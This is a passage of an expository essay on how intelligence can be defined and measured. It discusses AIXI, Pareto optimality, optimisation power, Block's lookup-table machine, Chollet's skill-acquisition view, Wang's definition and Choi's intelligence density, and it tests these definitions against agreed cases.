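It is still unclear which machine to name. Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody has satisfactorily explained what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another and proved that this gives no stable answer. Another idea is to require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and some standard one. As Leike and Hutter point out, this only moves the problem to choosing the standard machine.

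The requirement also excludes fewer machines than one might hope. According to their calculations, the machine from the construction can need as few as 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs if AIXI is to abandon the favoured policy only when its expected reward falls below about 0.001. The translator in the other direction has to describe the favoured policy, but that description can be very short, as it is for "do nothing". So the requirement would rule out machines that favour complicated policies but not all those that favour simple ones.

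Leike and Hutter also discuss changing AIXI so that it deliberately explores. Averaged over time, this version will approach the best achievable reward in every computable environment, whatever its reference machine. But it has to try actions that it knows are probably disastrous. An agent can also meet this standard by walking into a trap, because even the best policy achieves little once the agent is trapped. Exploration makes an agent less dependent on its initial weights, but a definition that adds up scores across environments still has to specify how much each environment counts.

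### When every policy is optimal

Someone could try to avoid weights altogether by comparing agents one environment at a time. An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, which looked like a point in its favour. Leike and Hutter showed that every other policy is too. Their proof supposes that some policy π isn't Pareto optimal and derives a contradiction:

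1. There must then be a rival that does at least as well as π in every environment and better in one.
2. Since their results differ somewhere, there is a history after which π and the rival take different actions.
3. Consider an environment that produces this history. If the agent then acts as π would, it gets the maximum reward from then on, and otherwise it gets nothing.
4. The rival does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts step 1.

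Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because they favor π over its rivals. Each one is computable even if π isn't, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action.

Pareto optimality over all computable environments is empty in the strict sense, because learning that a policy has this property doesn't rule out any policy. The copying reward in the previous section made every policy optimal because the judge chose the goal after seeing the policy. Here the judge chooses nothing after seeing the policy, but the range of environments is so wide that, for every policy, it includes an environment that favors that policy.

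The learners that guess the device's eighth output are a small example of this. A method consists of one guess for each of the 128 patterns, so there are 2¹²⁸ methods. Changing the guess for any pattern makes the method right for one more mapping and wrong for another that it used to get right. No method does better than another on some mappings without doing worse on others, so they are all Pareto optimal.

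A shorter list of tasks can restore some content to the definition. Suppose the only tasks are to find cheese on the left and to find cheese on the right, and a mouse can smell where the cheese is. A mouse that always goes left succeeds at the first task and fails at the second. A mouse that follows the smell succeeds at both, so the first mouse isn't Pareto optimal. The list has to be quite restricted, though. Leike and Hutter note that their buddy environments need only a finite number of states, so excluding very complicated environments doesn't help.

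Even where Pareto optimality has content, it can be a weak recommendation. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard points out that an agent that starts out knowing a lot about Earth will do better here than AIXI. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, even though Google's self-driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

### Measuring success in bits

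Even with an agreed list of tasks, a judge needs a way to compare success at one task with success at another. Average utility doesn't provide one. As Yudkowsky explains in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities or multiplying them all by 5 leaves its preferences the same, so the utilities of two agents have no common scale.

His own proposal, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, needs only an order of preference. It measures how small a target the agent has hit:

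optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / all possible outcomes).

A commenter on that post considers a puzzle with eight possible states. One state is best, another is second best, and the other six are equally bad. Reaching the best state takes log₂(8/1) = 3 bits of optimisation power, reaching the second best takes log₂(8/2) = 2 bits, and reaching any of the rest takes none. This is the same formula as the one for a definition's content, but it counts outcomes instead of mappings.

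Bits from independent tasks add up, so solving the puzzle twice is worth six bits. The commenter found it odd that a puzzle-solving robot should seem more powerful just because someone has scrambled the puzzle again, and suggested using the average that we expect from one attempt. Yudkowsky does not, in any case, equate intelligence with optimisation power in a single area. He defines intelligence as efficient optimisation *across* different areas. (How to account for efficiency is a separate question, which belongs with the question of whether a system's inner workings matter.)

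The result also depends on how the judge counts outcomes. Another commenter imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads the next time someone tosses it. That AI can score at most about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and uses the energy of a star to keep checking that the coin is gone.

### Ten million identical bits

A commenter named Toby raised a more serious difficulty by comparing two tasks, each of which requires a system to output ten million bits.

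In the first task, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible outputs succeed, all 0s and all 1s. A system that prints either one has shown 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power, although a program of a line or two can do it. In the second task, the output has to sound like a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Vastly more outputs succeed, so the optimisation power is lower, but succeeding seems much harder and more like the work of an intelligent system.

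Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because we see at once that a short program will solve it, and we don't notice the mental work of finding that program. The first task would be the harder one for a mind that could only submit random strings to a tester that said yes or no. That mind might find it very easy to sing MP3s. He concluded that how impressive a solution looks to people is a more complicated notion than optimisation power and should be defined in terms of it. One way is to ask how hard it is to find a program that solves the task.

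His answer is right about random search, but another commenter pointed out that the difficulty depends heavily on the tester. If the tester gives a grade instead of a yes or no, the first task is still much easier than the second. Suppose it reports how many neighbouring pairs differ. Starting from any string, the system can flip every bit after a given point, which changes only whether the pair at that point differs. It keeps the flip if the number of differing pairs goes down and undoes it otherwise. It can fix all 9,999,999 pairs this way in as many tests, while random guessing with a yes-or-no tester would take about 2^9,999,999 attempts. The target is the same size in both cases, so optimisation power can't measure how hard it is to hit.

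The objection shows that a high score on one task can be a poor sign of intelligence, but not that optimisation power is empty, since a system that prints random bits will almost certainly score zero on the first task. Testing a system on many tasks should help, because the program that prints zeros will fail to produce a song, but adding up the bits doesn't solve the problem. If, say, one string in 2^5,000,000 is a nice song, a brilliant composer who fails the first task gets 5,000,000 bits in total, and the program that prints zeros gets almost twice as many. The task with the smallest target dominates the sum, so the judge still has to decide how much each task should count.

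Toby then asked Yudkowsky which set of tasks he had in mind, because the no-free-lunch theorem rules out weighting all tasks equally. Yudkowsky has elsewhere said that humans operate in the range of fairly simple processes in orderly universes, which is similar to Legg and Hutter's preference for short programs.

### Narrower ranges of tasks

In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a measure of *pragmatic general intelligence*. The judge specifies how likely an agent is to meet each environment and how likely it is to have each goal there. The agent's score is its expected success across these environments and goals, weighted by their probabilities. If the likely environments resemble ours, knowing how objects fall and how people behave will raise the score, and failing in a universe with different physics will hardly lower it.

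This is easier to test than universal intelligence because a tester can sample real kitchens, streets and offices instead of random programs. However, it gives no assurance about other worlds. For example, a learner that guesses the majority does well among the 37 near-majority mappings, but that doesn't show how it would do elsewhere. A judge could also rig the probabilities, just as they could rig the reference machine, so they have to justify the probabilities independently of the agents being compared. With Goertzel's measure, at least, that justification is a claim about our world that others can check.

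A judge can restrict the range further to tasks that humans do. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested in 2005 that a system with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people are paid for. Such a test is easy to understand, and people's results provide a standard of comparison. But Legg and Hutter warn that a machine could consist of separate programs for completing number sequences, recognising patterns in shapes and solving verbal analogies. It might get a respectable IQ score and be next to useless at anything else. We can assume that a person who does well on such tasks has other abilities too, but we can't assume this of a machine. A list of human tasks also leaves out abilities that people lack, such as navigating by echoes as bats do.

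*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) rejects both the widest range of tasks and the human range. It requires a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and argues that any definition covering "literally anything computable" isn't feasible. One of its reasons is the no-free-lunch theorem. The other is that an agent has finite energy, so if it spreads that energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero.

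Neither reason refutes universal intelligence. The theorem requires equal weights, which Legg and Hutter don't use. Their weights also add up to a finite total, so some finite number of environments carries 99% of it, and an agent can concentrate on those. An agent also doesn't need separate energy for each task if one method works for many of them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, though it can also hurt when they compete for capacity. And a scale can be useful even if nobody reaches the top. Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger complaint, that universal intelligence is hard to assess. Legg and Hutter admit that turning their definition into a practical test would be a major project.

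Goldfeder and colleagues object to using the human range, arguing that people aren't general at all. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but ordinary computers play far better, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected to this line of argument in December 2025, saying that Yann LeCun, one of the paper's authors, was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible tasks. We can predict little about what a brain will do from what it could learn in ideal conditions, as with the device whose owner can set its switches to any mapping.

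One proposal is to aim instead for *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, the ability to learn to outdo humans at anything humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. The measure is how quickly a system acquires new skills. A tester doesn't need a complete list of skills, and can give the system a new task and time how long it takes to learn it.

But it doesn't remove the need to choose tasks. If every possible task counted equally, no system would learn faster than another on average, for the same reason that no learner could beat 128 out of 256. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this by counting only tasks outside the human range that have "utility". They leave others to define that word, mentioning economic value and agreement within society as possibilities. This gap affects their own example, that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. If one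 system learns protein folding in a day and laundry folding in a year, and another does the reverse, we can't use the definition to decide which is more intelligent until someone decides how much each task counts.

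## Decide whether behaviour is enough, or how it is produced also counts

Once a judge has fixed the labelling, the goal and the tasks, a system's score depends only on its mapping, so two systems with the same mapping get the same score even if they work differently inside. For the three-input device, one engineer might build a majority circuit out of gates and another might store the eight correct answers in a lookup table, and nobody could tell the two apart by trying inputs.

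A definition that mentions only the mapping from inputs to outputs can still have substantial content. "Majority for all eight" has eight bits of content whichever engineer built the device. The usual objection to such definitions is that they count some things as intelligent that plainly aren't.

### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known version of the objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His target was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block first repaired some obvious weaknesses in the test as a definition of intelligence, so that his objection wouldn't depend on them.

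1. A machine may pass by accident or fail for some irrelevant reason. Intelligence should therefore be a disposition to pass, not one actual pass.
2. Judges are unreliable. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock question about them, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Other judges might reject an intelligent machine because of its machine-like style. Block drops the judge and supposes that someone can define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence. He doubts that anyone can, but grants it for the sake of argument.
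3. A paralysed person, or one who is playing dumb, has no disposition to reply sensibly but is still intelligent. Block therefore replaces the disposition with a capacity.

Conversational intelligence then becomes the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make. Block describes a machine that has this capacity:

1. A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite.
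2. A large team lists all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence.
4. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth. It continues like this until the hour is up.

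The machine meets the repaired definition, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls *psychologism*.

Psychologism doesn't require everyone to think as humans do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. He would still call them intelligent. He rules out only some kinds of processing, and admits he can't say much about which kinds, except that his machine's processing lacks "richness". He doesn't think he needs to say more, since anyone could reject a definition of life that included paper clips without having a better one.

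Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because what it does is so elementary, not because its intelligence is borrowed. He does compare it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. But he adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident, with no programmers.

### Two replies to Block

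Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that Block's machine isn't intelligent, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. On this view, the example supports a form of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, Ben-Yami writes that as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside".

This reply works only if an intelligent speaker would do something the machine wouldn't. For example, the speaker could keep talking into the sixty-first minute, for which the machine has nothing stored, or discuss this morning's news. Block had considered both, and pointed out that people can't keep up a conversation for five hundred years either, and that someone who has spent decades on a desert island can be intelligent without knowing the news. He also argued that the same trick would work for a robot, since sense organs can distinguish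 only a finite number of stimuli in a finite time, and programmers could in principle list those too.

A behaviourist could answer that people would be able to go on forever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died, whereas the machine still couldn't. Block accepts this. But to describe that idealised person, the behaviourist has to separate memory and motivation from the mechanisms that process language, and these are all facts about what goes on inside the person.

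The other reply is that the machine is physically impossible. Block himself roughly estimates that if 10¹⁵ twenty-word sentences make sense, and an hour's conversation has a hundred of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings to consider, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. He adds that smaller versions may be possible. Conversations that start the same way could share storage, the vocabulary could shrink to the 850 words of Basic English, and a machine that only has to match a bored human could use some of Weizenbaum's tricks.

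That answer works better against an analysis of the everyday concept than against an explication, because an explication may depart from ordinary usage in far-fetched cases if it is useful. Block recognised this and replied that nobody had given any reason to expect the behavioural definition to be fruitful.

The impossibility does help behaviourists in another way. If no such table can exist, any real machine that can talk sensibly for an hour about whatever comes up must be doing something cleverer than looking up whole conversations. Its behaviour is then good evidence about its processing. This doesn't hold for narrow tasks. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so a small table is enough to play it without losing.

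### The case for judging from outside

In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) argue, despite Block's argument, for a definition that refers only to inputs and outputs. They model it on *black-box testing*, in which engineers try inputs on a product and check the outputs without seeing how it works. They want to stop people from dismissing a machine with "that's not how humans think". Borrowing an idea from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, they compare that dismissal to studying submarines with a zoologist's definition of swimming.

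They then make a concession that brings them close to Block. If a task has few enough possible situations, a lookup table can choose the best output every time, and so be extremely skilled "without any other intelligence whatsoever". They conclude that skill is only part of intelligence, and propose a formula that adds up several quantities with adjustable weights:

- how well the system's internal model matches the world
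- how close its chosen actions bring that model to the goal, divided by the time it took to choose them
- how much its model, its planning and its speed improve with experience.

This definition covers more than the mapping. A tester can time a system and watch it learn from the outside, but its model of the world is internal. Sritriratanarak and Garcia acknowledge that they haven't described how to measure the definition's terms.

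The formula includes time because a system with correct knowledge and unlimited time could find the best plan by brute force. But it doesn't rule out lookup tables. It measures closeness to the goal as 1/(1 + distance) and, if all the weights are 1, divides this by the time taken to get the planning score. A planner that reaches the goal exactly after two seconds scores 1/2, while one that ends up a distance of 1 from the goal after a tenth of a second scores 5. A system that has stored a plan for every goal only has to look one up, and halving the lookup time doubles its planning score. Only the terms for learning could count against it, by an amount that depends on the weights.

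We can also exclude tables directly. Suppose the list of possible devices contains a circuit and a table for each of the 256 mappings, making 512 devices. "Follows the majority for all eight inputs" admits two of them and is worth eight bits. Adding "without using a table" leaves one device, for a total of nine bits. On its own, the second condition is worth only one bit and admits a circuit that always sides with the minority. A condition on the process can therefore supplement a condition on the mapping but can't replace it.

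Most people who want to supplement a behavioural definition add a condition about resources, learning or incomplete knowledge. They expect lookup tables to fail this condition, so they don't exclude tables explicitly.

### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as *efficient* optimisation across different areas takes into account how behaviour is produced. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* explains why efficiency matters. If Bill Gates gave you ten billion dollars, you would be much better able to achieve your goals in a wide range of environments, but you wouldn't be any more intelligent. The paper therefore suggests dividing a system's optimisation power by the resources it uses. This would also deal with Block's machine, which would need more memory than the universe could hold.

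The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources "makes little sense". He suggested using a *production function*, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on each of its inputs and features. This could show how much the output would rise with, say, a little more memory.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky admits that dividing optimisation by the number of operations used is naive. He compares a mind that achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion operations and one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he thinks the second mind is probably much better designed. Suppose a mind tries one random answer per operation and keeps the best. With a trillion operations, its best answer will typically be about a one-in-a-trillion result, which is worth 40 bits. Two trillion operations would typically get it only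 41 bits, and reaching 80 would take about 10²⁴. Random guessing could therefore explain the first mind's result but not the second's.

Dividing by the number of operations also favours tiny systems. A switch that picks the better of two outcomes in a single operation achieves one bit per operation, 25 billion times the ratio of either mind.

Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded that economics had the answer. He pointed out that measuring how much output rises with an additional unit of some input is still division, only with smaller quantities. Economists can compare different inputs and outputs by their market prices, but somebody has to work out those prices, and "a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations". Many of a mind's inputs and outputs also have no common unit. If someone draws on a thousand memories to write an essay, it isn't clear how many resources they have used.

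He falls back on a *partial ordering*, in which one system is more intelligent than another if it performs better with the same resources, and some pairs have no ranking. This is enough for the comparison he cares about most. Natural selection has had 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, 10⁴⁴ experiments, and he is confident that human engineers with the same resources would produce far better designs. But the ordering doesn't rank the two minds in his example until someone tests them with equal resources, and even then one might win when each has a trillion operations and the other when each has two trillion.

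Legg and Hutter reject resource limits altogether. In a passage that Wang quotes, they call them "either superfluous, or wrong", because we don't normally judge something's intelligence relative to the resources it uses. Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, explicit or not. He is right about the tests, but a time limit doesn't turn the score into a ratio of correct answers to time used. Examiners give everyone the same hour and count the correct answers. Dividing that count by the minutes used would reward someone who answered the first question in ten seconds and then stopped.

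Block discusses a related amendment, which he credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It requires a system to produce its sensible replies without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block notes that anyone who accepts this has accepted psychologism, because it is a condition on the processing. He also asks whether the system has to avoid exponential growth altogether or only put it off for long enough. If putting it off is enough, some version of his machine may still pass. If not, people may fail, since our brains may only put it off.

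Block also describes a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It may need no exponential search, since it solves the same equations repeatedly. Block thinks it isn't intelligent, because it is calculating particle paths, not thinking about the question. He concedes that he has only sketched the argument. Many people will find this example less convincing than the first, because the simulation, unlike the table, works out replies that nobody prepared.

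### Counting what a system had to be given

Sritriratanarak and Garcia credit the distinction between skill and intelligence to the AI researcher François Chollet, who set it out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argues that skill at a fixed task is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can produce it by building in the solution, or by training the system on so many examples that little in the test is new to it. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. By this definition, a system is more intelligent the less it relies on *priors* (the knowledge it starts with) and experience, and the further it has to go beyond them.

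On Chollet's view, systems that give the same answers can differ in intelligence. Three systems could all compute the parity of 20 bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The first is a table of all 1,048,576 answers. The second is a program with the parity rule built in. The third starts out knowing only that the answer depends on how many of the bits are 1. It sees 21 examples, one for each number of 1s from 0 to 20, and then gets the other 1,048,555 combinations right. On this view, only the third has shown any intelligence, because the developers gave the others everything they needed. Even the third gets less credit than a system that learned as fast without being told what the answer depends on.

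Learning is behaviour too, so a table can imitate it. After 21 examples in a fixed order, the learner may have seen any of 2²¹ patterns of outputs, and someone can then ask about any of 2²⁰ combinations. A table covering every case would need about 2.2 trillion entries, and from outside it would appear to learn exactly as the third system does. The size of its priors counts against it. Chollet's formal measure uses description lengths, which no program can compute in general. His ARC puzzles take a more practical approach and assume only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count.

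Systems that have finished learning score poorly under a definition of intelligence based on learning. A chess master who can no longer form new memories might still find brilliant moves, but would acquire new skills very slowly. Sritriratanarak and Garcia describe a similar case, a neural network so fully trained that it can get better at recognising one kind of object only by getting worse at another. By their definition it has stopped learning, so they recommend testing a system's learning while it still has spare storage.

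### Working without enough knowledge or time

Wang takes the lack of knowledge and resources as the starting point. On his definition, a system that processes information is intelligent if it can "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". In more detail, the system must be

- *finite*, which every real system is, so Wang adds that it has to manage its limited time and memory itself
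- able to work in *real time*, with new tasks arriving at any moment and answers losing value as they get later
- *open* to tasks and information that nobody planned for.

Wang wants to exclude conventional programs. He argues that if every kind of problem-solving counted as intelligent, AI would be the same thing as computer science and nobody would need a separate concept. For him, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", rather than being unable to solve problems. By this standard, neither a sorting program nor Block's machine is intelligent. The sorting program already has a procedure that works for every valid list, and it never changes.

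Wang's view conflicts with universal intelligence, which gives AIXI the highest possible score. AIXI has unlimited computing power and, as Wang describes it, basically evaluates every possibility and picks the best. He doesn't consider that an intelligent way to solve a problem.

In Wang's definition, a system adapts if its adjustments make sense given its past experience, even if the future turns out differently and they make things worse. This is fair to a farmer who prepares for a hard winter and gets a mild one. But a system could apparently meet the definition while failing at nearly everything it tries. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, accepts most of the definition but suggests giving success at tasks slightly more weight. This would bring the definition closer to how people use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts. It would also let a judge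 rank two systems that both keep adapting, though someone would have to choose the tasks.

### Intelligence density

Choi doesn't ask how a system learned what it can do. He starts from the idea that a lookup table has to grow with the number of its answers and a general method doesn't, and turns it into a formula:

intelligence density = log₂ *N* / *C*

*C* is the length in bits of the program and data needed to specify the system. *N* is the number of *independent* outputs it can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one barely shortens the description of the other. The April 2026 paper focuses less on the density at any one size than on what happens as the problems get bigger. A system *knows* a domain if *N* grows without limit while *C* stays fixed.

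| System | log₂ *N* | *C* in bits | Density | Choi's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | About 0 | More than 0 | About 0 | No computation |
| Stored replies to every 100-word conversation | 1,300 | 10⁴⁰³ | 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | Memorises |
| Circuit that adds two *n*-bit numbers | 2*n* | Proportional to *n* | Constant | Computes but doesn't know |
| Program that multiplies two *n*-digit numbers | 6.6*n* | 800 | 6.6*n*/800 | Knows |

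The figures in the second row assume a vocabulary of 10,000 words, which gives 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations and about 1,300 bits for each stored reply. Longer conversations make the density even lower. Choi also has an argument that doesn't depend on astronomical numbers. Someone can ask for the product of any two whole numbers, and a finite book can't list infinitely many products, so a book that answers all such questions must contain a method.

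The verdict on the adder is more surprising. An addition program and an 8-bit adder give the same answer to every sum that fits the circuit, but only the program counts as knowing addition, because longer numbers require a bigger circuit. This distinction is reasonable if the question is whether a system has a general method, but one adder's input-output mapping wouldn't reveal it.

The definition counts outputs, but for the adder Choi counts pairs of inputs. Two 8-bit numbers form 65,536 pairs but have only 511 different sums. The verdict is the same either way, since the density is constant in both cases. The choice does matter for programs that answer yes or no. A program that tests whether a number is prime has only two outputs, so its density never grows, and by the definition it doesn't know which numbers are prime, however large the numbers it can handle. If we count inputs instead,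 the density of a program that answers "no" to everything grows without limit.

### A program that repeats its input

A program that prints whatever someone types might be 100 bits long, however long its input is. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs of *n* bits, so it has 2ⁿ different outputs. Most long strings don't help describe one another, so these outputs are as independent as the products in the multiplication example. The density is about *n*/100, which grows without limit, so the echo program counts as knowing its domain.

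The echo program even has a higher density than the multiplication program. Two 1,000-digit numbers take about 6,600 bits to write down, and for inputs of that length the echo program's density is 66, while the multiplication program's is about 8.

Choi's general argument covers echoes, though he doesn't discuss them. He argues that a short rule applied step by step can't compress a typical input, so its outputs stay as varied as its inputs, which is obviously true of copying. His practical test is to pick a problem too large for stored answers, then check that each step follows from the last by a short, regular rule and that the system stops at the right point. The echo program passes both checks, because it copies one symbol after another and stops at the end of the input.

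Requiring outputs that nobody could predict from the input doesn't solve the problem. Anyone who has the input and the program can produce the output, so given the input, an output never needs a description much longer than the program. The requirement therefore excludes products as well as echoes. Counting computing time doesn't help much either, because adding two numbers takes roughly as many steps as copying them.

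Choi would presumably answer as he does for a source of random bits. He concedes that a truly random source "technically" meets the criterion, and says that correctness then decides whether a system's outputs are directed at a domain. But elsewhere in the paper he says that the definition of density makes no reference to correctness, and that a system whose density grows without limit while its answers are wrong is "a powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer, not an unintelligent one". By that standard, the echo program is intelligent. The abstract describes knowing as producing correct outputs, but the formal definition leaves out the word "correct".

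If we require correctness, the echo program no longer counts as knowing multiplication, because it prints 34 and 27 instead of 918 when given 34 and 27. But it still counts as knowing copying, a domain in which all its answers are correct. Choi accepts that correctness is always relative to a domain, and gives the example of number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. He also considers it an advantage that his measure needs no externally defined reward or specified environment. But once the definition includes correctness, someone has to specify the correct answers, which amounts to setting a goal. If the judge may specify them after seeing what a program prints, every program is correct in some domain, and the requirement excludes nothing.

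## Compare the definition with known cases and with predictions that can fail

Most people would not call the echo program intelligent, whatever its density. They already know of many things that are intelligent and many that aren't, and a program that copies its input belongs with those that aren't. A definition can pass all the earlier checks and still fail this comparison with known cases, as Chen's imagined definition of intelligence as running speed does.

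### Sorting the cases

A judge can start with three lists: things that nearly everyone calls intelligent, things that nearly everyone calls unintelligent, and things people argue about. The judge has to write the lists before applying the definition, because otherwise they could move any case the definition gets wrong to the third list. The table applies three definitions to seven agreed cases.

| Case | Has outputs for its inputs | Covers 100 metres in under 20 seconds | Passes a written intelligence test |
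|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelligent** | | | |
| Surgeon who jogs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bedridden novelist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shepherd who can't read | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Not intelligent** | | | |
| Stone in a field | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Barrel rolling downhill | Yes | Yes | No |
| Program that prints the test's answers | Yes | No | Yes |

A definition can leave out something intelligent or let in something that isn't. Counting only the first kind of error favours broad definitions, such as the input-output definition, which leaves nothing out. A fairer score is the share of intelligent cases a definition admits minus the share of unintelligent cases it admits. The input-output definition admits every case, so it scores 100% − 100% = 0. An empty definition scores 0 on every possible list of cases, because it admits everything or nothing.

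The other two definitions tie at 67% − 25%, or 42 points, but only one can be corrected while remaining recognisably the same. If an examiner reads the questions aloud to the shepherd and writes new questions that the program has no answers for, both errors disappear. No similar change corrects the errors about the novelist and the barrel, because speed has little to do with why people put them on their lists.

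The score also depends on the choice of cases. If the list contained only healthy adults and stones, a definition of intelligence as running speed would get a perfect score. A useful list therefore needs cases that differ in intelligence but are alike in other ways, such as a person and an ostrich, which can both run.

Bacteria, chess programs and Block's conversation machine are disputed cases, so how a definition classifies them doesn't count against it. People want a definition largely to settle such cases, and they have more reason to accept its classifications if it has first classified the agreed cases well.

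### When a definition may overrule usage

Sometimes we should keep a definition even when it contradicts an agreed case. Chen retells Carnap's example of the word "fish", which once covered nearly everything that lives in the sea, including whales and seals. By the old usage, the zoologists' narrower concept wrongly excluded those animals. But the animals it still covered have much more in common, such as gills, so learning that something is a fish in the new sense supports more predictions.

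Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe how a measure can earn the right to overrule the judgements it started from. Their example is the thermometer:

1. People had an idea of temperature because some objects feel hotter than others.
2. Mercury turned out to expand in roughly the cases where people felt more heat.
3. Observers agreed well about the mercury, and laws became more regular when they used it. Samples of the same material, for example, melt at almost the same reading.
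4. Physicists then explained the expansion by the motion of molecules.

On a cold morning, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench. If a thermometer gives the same reading for both, we now conclude that they are the same temperature, despite how they feel.

Psychologists kept Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements, and dropped measures that didn't, such as reaction time. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl would trust a child's IQ score of 135 even if three teachers complained that the child was stupid, and would look for whatever had misled the teachers or held the child back. Trusting the score over the teachers is reasonable only if scores predict other things better than teachers do.

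The input-output definition also departs from ordinary usage by counting sand as intelligent, but this doesn't help anyone predict anything new about sand. A definition based on adaptation, which includes bacteria, might do better if researchers found laws that hold for both bacteria and people.

### Yudkowsky's list

Agreeing with known cases is only one thing to ask of a definition. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky lists eight. He had been reading Legg's catalogue of definitions, and dismissed the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists as "black boxes containing human parts". He wanted a definition to do the following:

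1. Separate form from function. The Turing test is like the advice that anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly, which is true but no help in building an aeroplane.
2. Allow degrees. An engineer needs to calculate lift, not just find out whether the machine left the ground.
3. Avoid being parochial to humans. The Wright brothers would not have got far with a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon.
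4. Permit comparisons between systems that have different goals.
5. Let an observer recognise intelligence from behaviour, without assuming that the system has a fixed goal or any goal at all.
6. Respect creative shortcuts. In real life, a chess player can pick the opponent's queen off the board.
7. Provide an operational test, meaning a procedure that someone can actually carry out.
8. Give very high marks to something that can build a Dyson sphere (a shell around a star that collects its energy), and not to something that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to.

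Yudkowsky admits that the seventh item conflicts strongly with the fourth and sixth. In chess, for example, players' results are simple to measure because the rules define the legal moves and the winner. If actions outside the rules also count, such as grabbing the queen, the tester has to consider everything a player could do. To compare a chess player with a composer, the tester needs a scale that covers both games and songs.

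He gives up the seventh item in his own definition. He says that optimisation power on a real problem, like a real-world probability, can be approximated but not measured exactly. This is a serious concession because it should be possible to refute a claim that one system is more intelligent than another, though rough tests can still refute some of these claims. The eighth item, in effect a short list of agreed cases, also helps with extremes, but not with two systems of similar ability.

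Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, asks for less than the second item. Wang regards comparison as more basic than measurement, so a system's "IQ" could be the percentage of compared systems it beats. Each test would add evidence but would not be conclusive. Wang also holds that systems built on very different ideas of intelligence can't be ranked together, so many of the comparisons people want can't be made.

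### "What the tests test"

Someone could instead make a definition testable by declaring that intelligence is whatever a test measures. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) criticised the intelligence tests that the US Army had given its recruits. He warned that because the results are numbers, people easily mistake such a test for a measure like a foot rule. Boring wrote *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, published the next year, before Lippmann's latest articles came out. It responded to the general confusion by saying that measurable intelligence is simply "what the tests test".

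This is an *operational definition*, which identifies a concept with the procedure for measuring it. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that scientific concepts should be defined this way, and the view, called *operationalism*, then became popular. It appeals to people because it avoids arguments about what a score means.

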